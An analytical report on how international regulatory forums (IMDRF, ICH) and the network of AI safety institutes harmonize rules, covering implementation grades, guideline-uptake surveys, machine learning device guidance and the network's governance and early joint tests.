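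Regulators also classify devices differently. If one country exempts low-risk devices from registration, its regulator has no assessment of them for others to use. The relying regulator must also check that the device is the same one the other regulator approved. Brazil requires the two to match in materials, manufacturing process, intended use and safety results, among other things. If some of the evidence is a trade secret, the regulators may need a confidentiality agreement, which can take a long time to negotiate.

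Two agencies that follow common guidance may still interpret the same data differently. Reliance can avoid this problem, because the company faces only one interpretation if the second agency relies on the first one's assessment. But the second agency is then less likely to catch a mistake by the first.

The danger grows when regulators rely on each other in a chain. Suppose one agency reviews a device in full, a second recognizes its decision, and a third relies on the second. The manufacturer now has three approvals based on a single review. The IMDRF tells regulators to specify whether they will accept a decision that came from an abridged review or recognition. It also suggests that they consider choosing a partner that many other regulators already rely on. This advice is sensible for a small agency that needs a trustworthy partner, but if many agencies follow it, one regulator's error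 could spread to all their markets.

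## How far members follow the guidance and what it has changed

The implementation report that regulators can consult when choosing a partner, IMDRF (2026), covers 35 technical documents and uses four grades:

- Implemented: the regulator follows all the relevant elements, concepts and principles of the document.
- Partly implemented: the regulator leaves some of these out, or applies the document to a smaller range of products.
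- Not implemented: the regulator has not started to put the document into practice, or has not finished.
- Not applicable: the document has no use in that country or region.

Members themselves rate how far they follow the guidance. The report leaves out the documents behind the single audit program and the GHTF documents that the forum still keeps. It covers two official observers, Argentina and Saudi Arabia, but not the affiliates.

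The 12 members of the Management Committee gave themselves 420 grades. Just over half (221) were for full implementation, about a third (143) for partial implementation, and 41 for no implementation. In the other 15 cases, the members considered the document not applicable.

| Member | Implemented | Partly | Not | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 28 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
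| Singapore | 24 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| China | 23 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Australia | 22 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| United States | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 20 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| South Korea | 17 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 13 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Canada | 12 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 9 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 20 | 12 | 1 |

Members that help write the guidance do not always follow it. Canada and Japan helped found both the GHTF and the IMDRF but are near the bottom of the table, while Singapore joined the committee later and is near the top. The 12 sets of grades are also not fully independent, because Switzerland's device rules closely follow the EU's, and the two have the same grade on 33 of the 35 documents.

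The UK's low score is probably partly due to Brexit. The EU's current device regulation took effect in 2021, just after the UK left the EU's system, so the UK did not inherit the rules that give the EU its high score. British officials may also grade more strictly than officials elsewhere.

### Which documents members adopt

The forum's terminology for adverse events is one of its two most widely adopted documents. It gives regulators and manufacturers common terms and codes for reporting problems with devices. Ten of the 12 members have fully implemented it, and China and Russia have partly implemented it. Ten members have also fully implemented the other document, which defines the main concepts of clinical evidence.

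Several documents rank next, with nine members fully implementing each. One is the Essential Principles, a general list of what a device must achieve to be safe and work as intended. Only Canada, the UK and the US have implemented it partly rather than fully. Two others define terms, one for software that is itself a medical device and the other for devices made or adapted for a particular patient.

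Members have adopted the common submission format much less widely. The format is a standard table of contents for applications to sell a device. Brazil, Canada, China, Singapore and the US have fully implemented the version for all devices except diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. The EU, Japan, Australia, Switzerland and the UK have not implemented that version at all.

Private firms do much of the checking in the EU, so a format for applications to a regulator is less useful there. But this does not explain the case of Japan, whose regulator reviews many applications itself. The Japanese regulator may have its own established format that would be hard to replace.

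The US has fully implemented the submission format but only part of the Essential Principles, while the EU has fully implemented the principles but not the format. Each seems to have fully adopted the document that suited its existing system, since the FDA handles applications itself and European device law starts from a list of general safety requirements.

A 2023 guide to checking the production of personalized devices comes last. Manufacturers of these devices can't simply test a sample from a batch of identical products. Only Singapore has fully implemented the guide, while ten members have implemented it partly and the UK has not implemented it.

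Fewer members have fully implemented the newer cybersecurity guidance, and this seems to be partly because they have had less time. Eight have fully implemented the general principles from 2020, but only four have done so for the 2023 guidance on older devices, and three for the 2023 guidance on listing a device's software components. Age can't be the whole explanation, because only four members have fully implemented a 2016 document on common data for identifying devices.

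Members are most likely to adopt definitions and general principles, and least likely to adopt formats and detailed procedures. An agency can accept a definition without buying a new computer system, and it can often argue that its existing law already satisfies a general principle. Such guidance is therefore easier to adopt, but adopting it may change less.

The adverse event terminology is a more impressive success, because a regulator has to use the actual codes. When others use them too, it can compare accident reports from abroad with its own. A related 2024 document on which data regulators should exchange about these events is more demanding, and only five members have fully implemented it.

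### What the grades can show

The previous year's report, IMDRF (2025), covers 34 of the same 35 documents. On those 34, the number of grades for full implementation among the 12 members rose from 194 to 217. Australia, China and South Korea account for 21 of the net gain of 23. Australia, for instance, went from not implementing the two main documents on unique device identifiers to implementing both fully. Australia and China also both moved from partial to full implementation of the same five documents, which deal with the outside bodies that review devices for regulators.

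Some grades fell. The US dropped from full to partial implementation of a 2014 framework for sorting medical software by risk, and Australia went from full implementation of the 2016 data document to none. Neither document had changed, so either the regulators' practice had changed or the officials filling in the form judged it differently. The reports give no reasons for individual grades, so an outsider can't tell which.

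The categories are also broad. A regulator that has adopted nearly all of a document gets the same grade as one that has adopted a small part, and a regulator that is about to finish gets the same grade as one with no plans to begin.

Members that report full implementation may also have changed little in response to the guidance. About six months after the playbook on reliance was published, Australia, Brazil, the EU and Singapore rated themselves as having fully implemented it. They probably did much of what it describes before it existed, and Australia, Brazil and Singapore supplied some of its examples.

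A full grade shows that a regulator believes its practice matches a document, but not that the document changed that practice. This matters most for the EU, whose officials played a large part in the GHTF's work. Some of its high score may reflect international guidance that was based on existing European practice.

Regulators have some reason to grade themselves generously, because the forum expects members to use its documents and other agencies may consult the grades when choosing whom to rely on. But the UK has given itself only two full grades, which suggests that at least some members are candid. Comparisons between documents are more reliable than comparisons between countries. The same regulators graded the adverse event terminology and the production guide, so a lenient grader would raise both scores. Leniency is therefore unlikely to explain why the terminology received ten full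 grades and the guide only one.

### Asking the companies

The ICH has a better check on its regulators because it also asks drug companies what happens in practice. It commissioned surveys in 2019, 2021 and 2024 from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a British research organization owned by the data company Clarivate. According to Pink Sheet's *ICH Evaluates Guideline Uptake By New And Old Members*, the ICH wanted an independent third party to run the first study. The ICH's long-term goal was for all its regulators to implement all its guidelines.

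CIRS distinguishes implementing a guideline from adhering to it, which means applying it adequately in day-to-day work. A regulator could publish a guideline as its own while its reviewers still ask for something else. Companies are well placed to notice because they receive the reviewers' questions.

In the first survey, 32 companies answered questions about 15 authorities. Brennan (2019) reported in *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* that implementation was highest among the five longest-standing regulators: those of the EU, the US, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Nearly all the authorities had implemented the three Tier 1 guidelines, which the ICH requires of new members.

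Two of these three, on stability testing and on manufacturing active ingredients, were also among the guidelines that authorities had modified most. The authorities all considered their changes justified, saying they clarified the text without adding requirements. A company might disagree, since even a clarification gives it another national text to read. High implementation rates can therefore hide differences between the versions in use.

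Companies and regulators generally agreed about which guidelines the regulators had implemented. The exceptions in 2019 included the standards for sending reports of side effects and for submitting applications electronically. Regulators all said they were adhering to the guidelines they had implemented, and companies mostly agreed or thought it was too early to judge.

The second survey covered 55 guidelines, ten authorities that did not found the ICH, and 30 companies that developed new drugs. *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) lists the reasons CIRS heard for slow progress on some guidelines: they contained additional requirements or conflicted with local ones, and some agencies lacked the capacity to apply them or did not understand them well enough.

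Two of the guidelines that regulators were slower to adopt cover electronic reports of side effects and the ICH's standard dictionary of medical terms. Device regulators have also been slow to adopt common data formats, but the IMDRF's own terminology is widely used. A shared vocabulary is evidently harder for some agencies to adopt, particularly those with few staff.

### The 2024 survey

The third survey covered 64 guidelines, 19 authorities and 26 companies, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All the authorities and 70% of the companies that CIRS approached took part. GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a trade news report, gives the results for three groups of regulators.

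Ten of the authorities were members from outside the founding group, including those of Brazil, China, Singapore and the UK. Nine of the ten had implemented and were adhering to at least four of the five Tier 2 guidelines. The tenth had done so for only two, but it may still have been within its five-year deadline. For Tier 3 guidelines, the share implemented and adhered to ranged from 5% to 95%, and seven of the ten authorities reached at least half.

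For the second group, the five longest-standing regulators, CIRS looked only at selected Tier 3 guidelines. It found that these regulators had implemented between 86% and 100% of them, but that adherence ranged from 28% to 86%. At least one regulator had therefore implemented most of these guidelines but was adhering to fewer than a third.

This is the most informative result in the three surveys, but it doesn't necessarily mean the regulator was ignoring what it had agreed to. Reviewers can't apply a guideline until a company submits something the guideline covers. The guidelines with the weakest results in this group included one on making drugs continuously instead of in batches, which relatively few companies do.

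Two of the other guidelines with low survey rates let companies do less. One is the addendum that allows a company to argue for skipping a two-year rat study. The other lets companies collect less safety information in some late trials of drugs whose effects are already well understood. The experience of Japanese trial staff suggests that regulators may be slower to give up data than to ask for more, but the survey rates alone can't establish this.

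The third group consisted of observers. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that Argentina, Nigeria and South Africa had all implemented the guidelines on stability testing and good clinical practice. Two of them had also implemented the guideline on manufacturing active ingredients, and the other was working on it.

CIRS also reported that the rate for Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. The rate for Tier 3 rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, mainly because of increases in Brazil, China and Turkey.

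These figures can't be averages for the ten newer members. If nine of them reached at least 80% on Tier 2 and the tenth reached 40%, the average would be at least 76%, not 73%. The trend probably covers a different set of authorities. It is still evidence of direction, but it shouldn't be compared with the ranges.

Regulators had something to gain from a good result. According to Swissmedic, one purpose of the survey was to help determine whether members were eligible for the Management Committee elections of June 2024. Observers could also use the results to show that they qualified for membership. This makes the companies' answers more valuable as a check on the regulators' claims, and CIRS again found that the two generally matched.

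The match is reassuring but has limits. EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* cites the survey as showing that the EU adequately implements and adheres to the guidelines "without introducing unjustified modifications". This wording does not rule out modifications that the EU considers justified.

Companies were less satisfied in a survey about new manufacturing technology, which ISPE, an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, presented at a conference in October 2024. According to SmartBrief's *Industry, regulators rally against barriers to innovation*, 48% of respondents called regulatory challenges a significant disincentive to investing in such technology. Their complaints included regulators' varying interpretations of ICH guidelines. This is compatible with the CIRS results, because two regulators can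 both apply a guideline conscientiously and still interpret it differently.

Speakers at the same conference discussed the guideline on managing manufacturing changes after a drug's approval, which the ICH had agreed on in November 2019. ISPE described the guideline's implementation worldwide as slow, and it was still among the least implemented guidelines in the 2024 survey.

The 2024 survey appears to be the latest, as Swissmedic's account of the Assembly's June 2026 meeting does not mention another. A new survey would find some earlier implementation out of date, because regulators have to start again whenever the ICH revises a guideline. For example, almost every authority had implemented the stability guideline by 2019, but the ICH published a new version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, and regulators can now begin to implement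 it.

### How long companies wait to apply

One possible benefit of common guidelines is that companies apply to sell a drug in more countries soon after its first approval, because they don't have to produce new evidence for each country. Dangy-Caye, Mousset, Kermad and colleagues looked for this effect in *Harmonizing health* (*Frontiers in Medicine*, 2025).

The researchers used a CIRS database of applications from 14 multinational companies. For each drug with a new active substance, they measured the time between its first approval anywhere and the company's application in the market they were studying. They took the median over three-year periods to smooth out unusual years, then compared its level before a country's regulator became an ICH observer or member with its level in 2022.

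| Market | Change in median wait (days) |
|---|---|
| China | −622 |
| Brazil | −289 |
| Indonesia | −279 |
| Chinese Taipei | −73 or −143 |
| Saudi Arabia | −71 |
| Singapore | +12 |
| India | +40 |
| Malaysia | +43 |
| South Korea | +77 |

The article gives two figures for Chinese Taipei, 73 days in the text and 143 in the chart, without explaining the difference. Egypt was also in the sample, but it became an ICH member too recently for a comparison.

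Companies took less time to apply in five markets and more time in four. The decreases were mostly much larger than the increases, but it is hard to conclude from this that joining the ICH reliably makes companies apply sooner. South Korea fits this theory poorly, because companies took longer to apply there even though it went from newcomer to member of the ICH's Management Committee.

South Korea's short wait before it joined may be part of the reason. The median rose by 77 days, or 63%, which implies that it had been only about four months. Companies were already applying quickly, so there was little room to improve. In China the median wait must have been more than 20 months before it joined, and a wait that long could fall for many reasons.

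Dangy-Caye and colleagues note that, besides joining the ICH and adopting its guidelines, China began to accept data from foreign trials, shortened its reviews of requests to start trials and made it easier to take part in international trials. Any of these other reforms could also have persuaded companies to apply sooner. Some of them were in line with ICH guidelines, so it may not make sense to separate them completely from membership.

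The study has no control group of countries that stayed out of the ICH. If waits also fell in those countries, something else, such as companies' growing interest in emerging markets, would be the better explanation. Because countries joined in different years, researchers could also check whether waits in each country began to fall soon after it joined or had already been falling for years, which a single before-and-after figure can't show.

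The paper acknowledges that a government determined to improve its regulator may both join the ICH and speed up its own procedures, and that company strategy affects where drugs go first. Reliance could even lengthen the wait, because a company may delay applying until the agency that the country relies on has approved the drug. In Singapore, 72% of applications in 2021 and 2022 went through some form of reliance, and the wait had grown slightly. No applications in China went through reliance in those years, and the wait there had fallen the most.

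The measure stops when the company applies, so it excludes the time patients wait for the regulator's review. It also excludes drugs that companies never submit in a country. If harmonization persuaded a company to submit an old drug it would otherwise have left out, that late application could lengthen the median wait even though patients would be better off.

Three of the eight authors worked for the drug company Sanofi, and two had worked there before. The other three worked for CIRS, which ran the ICH's surveys and counts Sanofi among its members. Drug companies want harmonization, so the authors' employers had an interest in a favorable result. The authors disclosed these connections and reported the markets where the wait grew as well as those where it shrank.

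At most, the study suggests that joining the ICH may have helped shorten the wait in some countries, especially those reforming their drug regulation at the same time.

### The missing evidence on safety

None of these reports measured whether harmonization reduced harm to patients. The IMDRF counts documents, CIRS asked about regulators' behavior, and the study of waiting times recorded when companies applied. ICH (2021), the ICH's 30th anniversary publication, has a chapter on how harmonization improves patients' health, but the ICH has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

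Research on individual requirements, such as the figures on late side effects in the toxicology dispute, comes closest to safety evidence, but it does not follow patients after the rules changed.

Faster access could also improve health, possibly by enough to outweigh a small loss of information about side effects. But an earlier application helps patients only if the regulator approves the drug, the health system pays for it and the drug is better than the treatments they already have. Converting 622 days into a number of lives saved requires assumptions about all three.

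A useful study would compare how often regulators withdrew drugs or added serious warnings before and after a particular guideline took effect, and do the same in countries that adopted it at other times. It would have to account for changes in the kinds of drugs that companies develop, and for better monitoring, which can make drugs look more dangerous simply because doctors report more of the harm.

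The adverse event terminology for devices could make such work easier. Ten regulators now fully use the same codes, so researchers could count the same kind of failure in several countries. They would still need to know how many devices were in use in each country and how much of the harm went unreported.

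## What device regulators have agreed about machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a training program finds patterns in data, such as thousands of labeled X-rays, and produces a model that applies those patterns to new cases. Since 2022, regulators on the IMDRF's Management Committee have approved guidance on medical devices that contain such models. The forum's work on AI now consists mainly of four documents, although the one on change control plans covers all medical device software.

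| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Key terms and definitions | Approved April 2022 | A common vocabulary |
| Good machine learning practice | Final, January 2025 | Ten principles for developing, testing and monitoring devices |
| Predetermined change control plans | Final, August 2026 | How a regulator can approve software changes in advance |
| Life cycle framework | Draft, April 2026 | Advice for each stage from planning to withdrawal |

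### From three regulators to the whole forum

The principles of good machine learning practice began outside the IMDRF. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten of them on 27 October 2021, in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The three agencies named the IMDRF as one of the bodies that could take the work further.

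The forum set up a working group in the summer of 2023, with one chair from the FDA and one from the MHRA. The chairs, Diamond and Pearson (2023), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled (AI/ML) Working Group* that the group would start from the ten existing principles. They wanted a quick consensus because the technology was changing fast and companies from other fields, such as software engineering, were starting to make devices. They also wanted to keep regulators' approaches from diverging. Preventing divergence is easier than the ICH's task with animal studies, where each authority already had a rule to defend.

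The group first met on 13 September 2023. By March 2024 it had two subgroups, one working on generative AI and the other checking the principles against the forum's existing documents (Shedd, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group*).

The IMDRF published a draft on 1 July 2024. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, described it as identical to the 2021 text. The engineers' society ISPE, in its *IMDRF (Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled) WG Comment Form* (2024), recommended that the forum build on the three regulators' work, although the forum was already doing so. The consultation closed on 30 August, according to IMDRF's *AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices Working Group Updates* (2024).

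The IMDRF published the final version in January 2025. In *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) called it "practically identical" to the 2021 principles. After the consultation, the group added that manufacturers should make sure their results are reproducible and consider the infrastructure they need to run and monitor a model. It also put more emphasis on how a device interacts with patients and the people who care for them.

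The working group finished the principles a little over 16 months after its first meeting, less than the 18 to 24 months the IMDRF allows. But three regulators had already done most of the drafting, and the final principles came more than three years after those regulators published their text. The IMDRF mainly got other regulators to accept an existing text.

### What the principles ask for

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out the ten principles in about three pages. One is that manufacturers should keep training data independent of test data. If a company trains a model to spot pneumonia and tests it on other X-rays of the same patients, the model may do well on the test because it has learned peculiarities of those patients or of the hospital's scanner, and then fail at another hospital. The IMDRF therefore wants manufacturers to look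 for overlap between the two datasets in patients, sites and collection methods.

Another principle is to test how well the device and its users perform together. A model that is accurate by itself can still do harm if doctors trust it when it is wrong. Manufacturers should consider whether users understand the model's outputs and limitations, and whether they might rely on it too much.

A third is that manufacturers should monitor a model in use after the sale and control the risks of retraining it, since a new version can be worse than the old one, overall or for some patients.

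None of this is controversial, and the IMDRF gives no numbers. It recommends a sample of "adequate size" and an "appropriate level" of monitoring. Regulators could agree on the text without settling how accurate a device has to be, which is probably the hardest question in reviewing one.

### How much a regulator has to change

By September 2026, nine of the 12 members of the IMDRF Management Committee had reported fully implementing the principles. Australia had partly implemented them, and Brazil and Russia had not implemented them. This is a high rate of implementation for a document less than two years old, and well above the rates for the 2023 cybersecurity documents.

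Some of the nine had little to do, because the United States, Canada and the UK had published almost the same text in 2021. The FDA's page on the principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now presents the IMDRF's version. The UK helped write the principles, which account for one of its two full grades.

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority aligned its requirements for machine learning devices with the IMDRF's principles in its guidelines on medical software, according to its *Medical Devices Industry Briefing* (2026). A company has to describe its model, the inputs and outputs, and the source, size and labeling of its training and test data. It also has to show how well the model performs and where it fits into clinical work.

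Singapore also expects the company's risk assessment to cover overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, and drift, in which changes in patients or equipment make it less accurate over time. A reviewer can check whether an application contains these things more easily than whether it follows a general principle.

Singapore and the UK still have the same grade, because the grades don't measure how much a regulator changed. Brazil reports no implementation, even though the IMDRF working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, lists two Brazilian officials as participants. The page lists nobody from China, which reports full implementation.

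The 2022 definitions have a similar record. Eight members, including Russia, have fully implemented them. Australia and Japan have done so partly, and Brazil has not. The UK considers them not applicable, although a British official co-chairs the current working group.

AI developers often use "validation" for checks they run while still adjusting a model. To a device regulator, it means objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. A regulator could therefore misunderstand a company that says its model was validated. The definitions document recommends avoiding the developers' sense of the word for medical devices, and IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) repeats that advice.

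### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the regulator before it makes a significant change to a device. This works for a heart valve, but a company may want to retrain a model every few months as it collects more data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the regulator approves planned changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass.

These plans reached the IMDRF by the same route as the principles. The American, Canadian and British regulators published five principles for them in October 2023, in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The IMDRF approved a project on the subject in September 2024. RAPS's *IMDRF plans new PCCP guideline, adds new affiliates* reports that the IMDRF approved a draft for consultation a year later. The IMDRF published the final document on 6 August 2026.

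IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) divides a plan into three parts. Imagine a company that sells software to help radiologists find tumors on lung scans. The regulator has approved it for all adults, but the training data included few people over 80, and the company wants to retrain the model as it obtains more scans from them. Its plan might contain:

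- **Description of changes.** The company will retrain the model on new scans from older patients and send the same update to every hospital.
- **Change plan.** Each new version must find at least 95% of the tumors in a separate set of scans from people over 80, and do no worse than the old version on younger adults. The company won't release a version that fails, and will tell hospitals about one that passes.
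- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the expected benefits against risks such as more false alarms, for each update and for all of them together.

If a new version passes, the company can release it without another application. But it can't use the plan to make the software look for heart disease as well, because the changes must stay within the device's original intended use. The company will probably also need approval to revise the plan itself, for example to lower the 95% threshold.

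To agree on a plan, the company and the regulator must settle details that the ten principles leave open. The IMDRF wants the criteria for accepting a change to be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, but it can leave each regulator to choose the numbers for each device. This is sensible because a suitable threshold for a tumor detector would be useless for software that measures heart rhythm.

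Including a plan makes the first application slower to prepare and harder to review, and some regulators have to meet a legal deadline whether or not an application includes one. A company in a hurry to start selling can leave the plan out and submit it with its first change to the device.

Some regulators were using such plans before the IMDRF finished its document. The FDA has authorized around 107 devices with plans, according to a news summary alongside Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance*. In Singapore's program, companies make software changes that the regulator has already approved, and the regulator monitors the results.

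But not every country accepts the plans. The US Congress explicitly authorized them in 2022, although the FDA had already allowed some (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The IMDRF's document gives regulators no new powers, and countries differ on which software changes need approval. The maker of the lung software might therefore update it immediately in one country and wait for a review in another, leaving hospitals with different versions.

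This could complicate reliance. A regulator that accepted a foreign approval of the original software would also have to decide whether to accept the plan, and therefore later versions that don't exist yet. The IMDRF tells regulators to consider the problem but doesn't propose a solution.

### The life cycle framework

The draft life cycle framework is much more detailed than the principles. The IMDRF approved the project in September 2024, and the working group submitted a draft on 16 January 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026). In March the Management Committee agreed to a 90-day consultation, which ran from 11 April to 11 July.

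The draft covers eight steps, from planning a device to withdrawing it from use. It advises manufacturers to ask at the start whether they need AI at all, or whether software with fixed rules would do the job. It also says they should be able to go back to an earlier version if an update causes problems. The draft recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model fail, and warns that clinicians who depend on a device for years may lose some of their skills.

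The working group describes the framework as neither regulation nor guidance and says it "does not imply a convergence of regulations across jurisdictions". The disclaimer is strange coming from a forum whose purpose is convergence. It probably makes the framework easier to agree on, since no regulator has to change its rules, but it also gives companies less reason to expect the same treatment everywhere.

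### Models without a defined use

Seven of the ten principles refer to a device's intended use, setting or patients. For the lung software, regulators know who the patients are, can establish which scans show tumors, and can work out what happens if the software misses one. They can therefore judge whether the test data are representative and whether the results are good enough.

They can't do this for a general-purpose model, which might answer a medical question, write a computer program and draft a contract. Its developer can't list everything people will use it for, so there is no obvious population to sample and no complete list of errors to test for. Even keeping the test data separate from the training data is difficult when the developer has trained the model on much of the public internet.

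The IMDRF recognizes some of these problems. It wrote in the introduction to its 2025 principles that generative AI may pose "a more fundamental challenge" to demonstrating how well a device performs. The principles themselves don't mention generative AI, even though a subgroup had worked on it.

The draft framework deals with general-purpose models only as components of medical devices. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's language model should look into the supplier's credibility, the model's version history and how often the supplier updates it. It should also consider how much the model's answers vary and how prone it is to hallucination. After release, the manufacturer should watch for unexpected behavior and for any decline in the device's performance caused by the supplier's changes to the model.

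This advice is for the device manufacturer, which may know little about how the supplier trained the model and have no control over its next update. The working group's list includes companies such as Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Medtronic and Roche, but no frontier developers. The group is well suited to medical devices but lacks the people who know most about the general-purpose models that some devices now contain.

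Even within medicine, regulators are still looking for an approach to generative AI. In October 2026, officials from the American FDA and the British MHRA, which lead the IMDRF's working group on AI, were discussing frameworks that would suit it better, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA's discussion paper on devices that use generative AI drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The earlier principles passed through consultation almost unchanged, but a common text on generative AI is likely to take much more negotiation.

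## What the network of AI safety institutes is and does

General-purpose models are hard to fit into device regulation, but testing them is the main job of the AI institutes. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) has four aims: to share research on advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, find shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and help other countries take part. The members did not promise much, since each aim is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

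The American hosts had much the same reasons for launching the network as the founders of the ICH had for launching theirs. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch, the hosts wanted to avoid duplicated work and a patchwork of global governance that could hold back innovation.

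### A new name and new priorities

By the summer of 2025, the UK and the US had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. When the network's members met in Canada that July, they discussed renaming the network too, but some opposed the change and the proposal failed. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports the disagreement as described by the head of the South Korean institute.

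The members agreed in San Diego in December to rename the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics in London and Washington probably mattered too, since the idea first came up after both governments had renamed their own institutes.

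The American institute has changed more than the network. By June 2025 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That month the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, assigned it to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the center's goals in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

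It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

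### Who may join, who coordinates and who pays

The network launched with ten members. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed the same ten in July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. NIST had called them "initial members", which suggests that the founders expected others to join.

The members do not appear to have published a rule on admission. The mission statement describes them as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", but it sets no conditions for applicants and no procedure for voting on applications or expelling members. An outsider can't tell whether India or Brazil, for instance, has been refused, is waiting or has never applied.

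Members don't have to attend every meeting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine of the ten members at the July 2025 meeting in Canada. The tenth, Kenya, took part in the joint tests published around that time, so it hadn't dropped out.

The United States was the first chair, and the members planned to discuss governance in San Francisco. The UK took over in December 2025 with the more modest title of Network Coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* refers to the UK's role "in 2026", so the term may last a year. The members have not published rules on how long a term lasts or how they choose a successor.

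There is also no sign of a common budget or a permanent secretariat like the ICH's. Members lead and staff projects themselves. They hold many of their meetings alongside large machine learning conferences that many of their experts would attend anyway, as they did in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul.

At the launch, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings made with AI. The money was not meant to fund the network's operations.

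| Source | Pledge (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American foreign aid agency | 3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | 1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 million |

The total includes only one year of the South Korean and Australian money, so the full commitment was larger. The largest single pledge came from USAID, but it was for several kinds of AI projects in developing countries, and the US government dismantled the agency in 2025.

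### How members decide and what companies may do

The members have not published a procedure for agreeing on documents. All ten agreed to the mission statement, and opposition from "some members" stopped the first attempt to rename the network. They seem to decide by consensus or something close to it, but nobody outside the network can say what would happen if a single member held out.

Companies are not members, but they do attend meetings. Leading AI developers joined the launch in San Francisco, along with academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network. Industry representatives also attended the meetings in San Diego and Seoul. According to UK AISI, discussions between members and the AI industry produced the list of questions that the network considers unsettled, so companies have had some influence on its agenda.

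Unlike the ICH and the IMDRF, the network has no public rules to limit that influence. An outsider can't tell, for example, whether a developer's staff may see or help write a draft.

Frontier developers have also supplied some money through the AI Safety Fund, an independently administered collaboration with philanthropies. The fund pledged $1 million at the launch. Because this sum is small and went toward research on safeguards, it gives companies far less influence than drug companies had when they paid for the ICH's secretariat.

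### Which members have legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office is the clearest exception to the rule that AI institutes only test and advise, because it supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The office also contributes to the network's technical work. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

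The other members mostly test models, do research and advise. They can't keep a model off the market, though their governments may regulate AI through another agency.

In the United States, testing is voluntary. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the June 2026 presidential order disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance. The firm expects voluntary arrangements to become more binding if enough companies join. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers, so a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered. Foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

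The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This is awkward for a network that wants comparable tests, because outsiders can't check how closely the American framework follows the network's guidance.

### Three joint tests

The network has reported three joint tests. Its members ran them mainly to learn how to test together, and focused less on how safe the models were.

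| Date | Models | Members taking part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Singapore, UK, US | Math, reading and languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | All except the US | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Unnamed | All except the US | Agents |

For the first test, the three institutes used a model from Meta that they could run without the company's help, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. All three gave it the same benchmark, a standard set of school math problems. The US institute recorded a score of 96.4%, while Singapore's recorded 89.9%.

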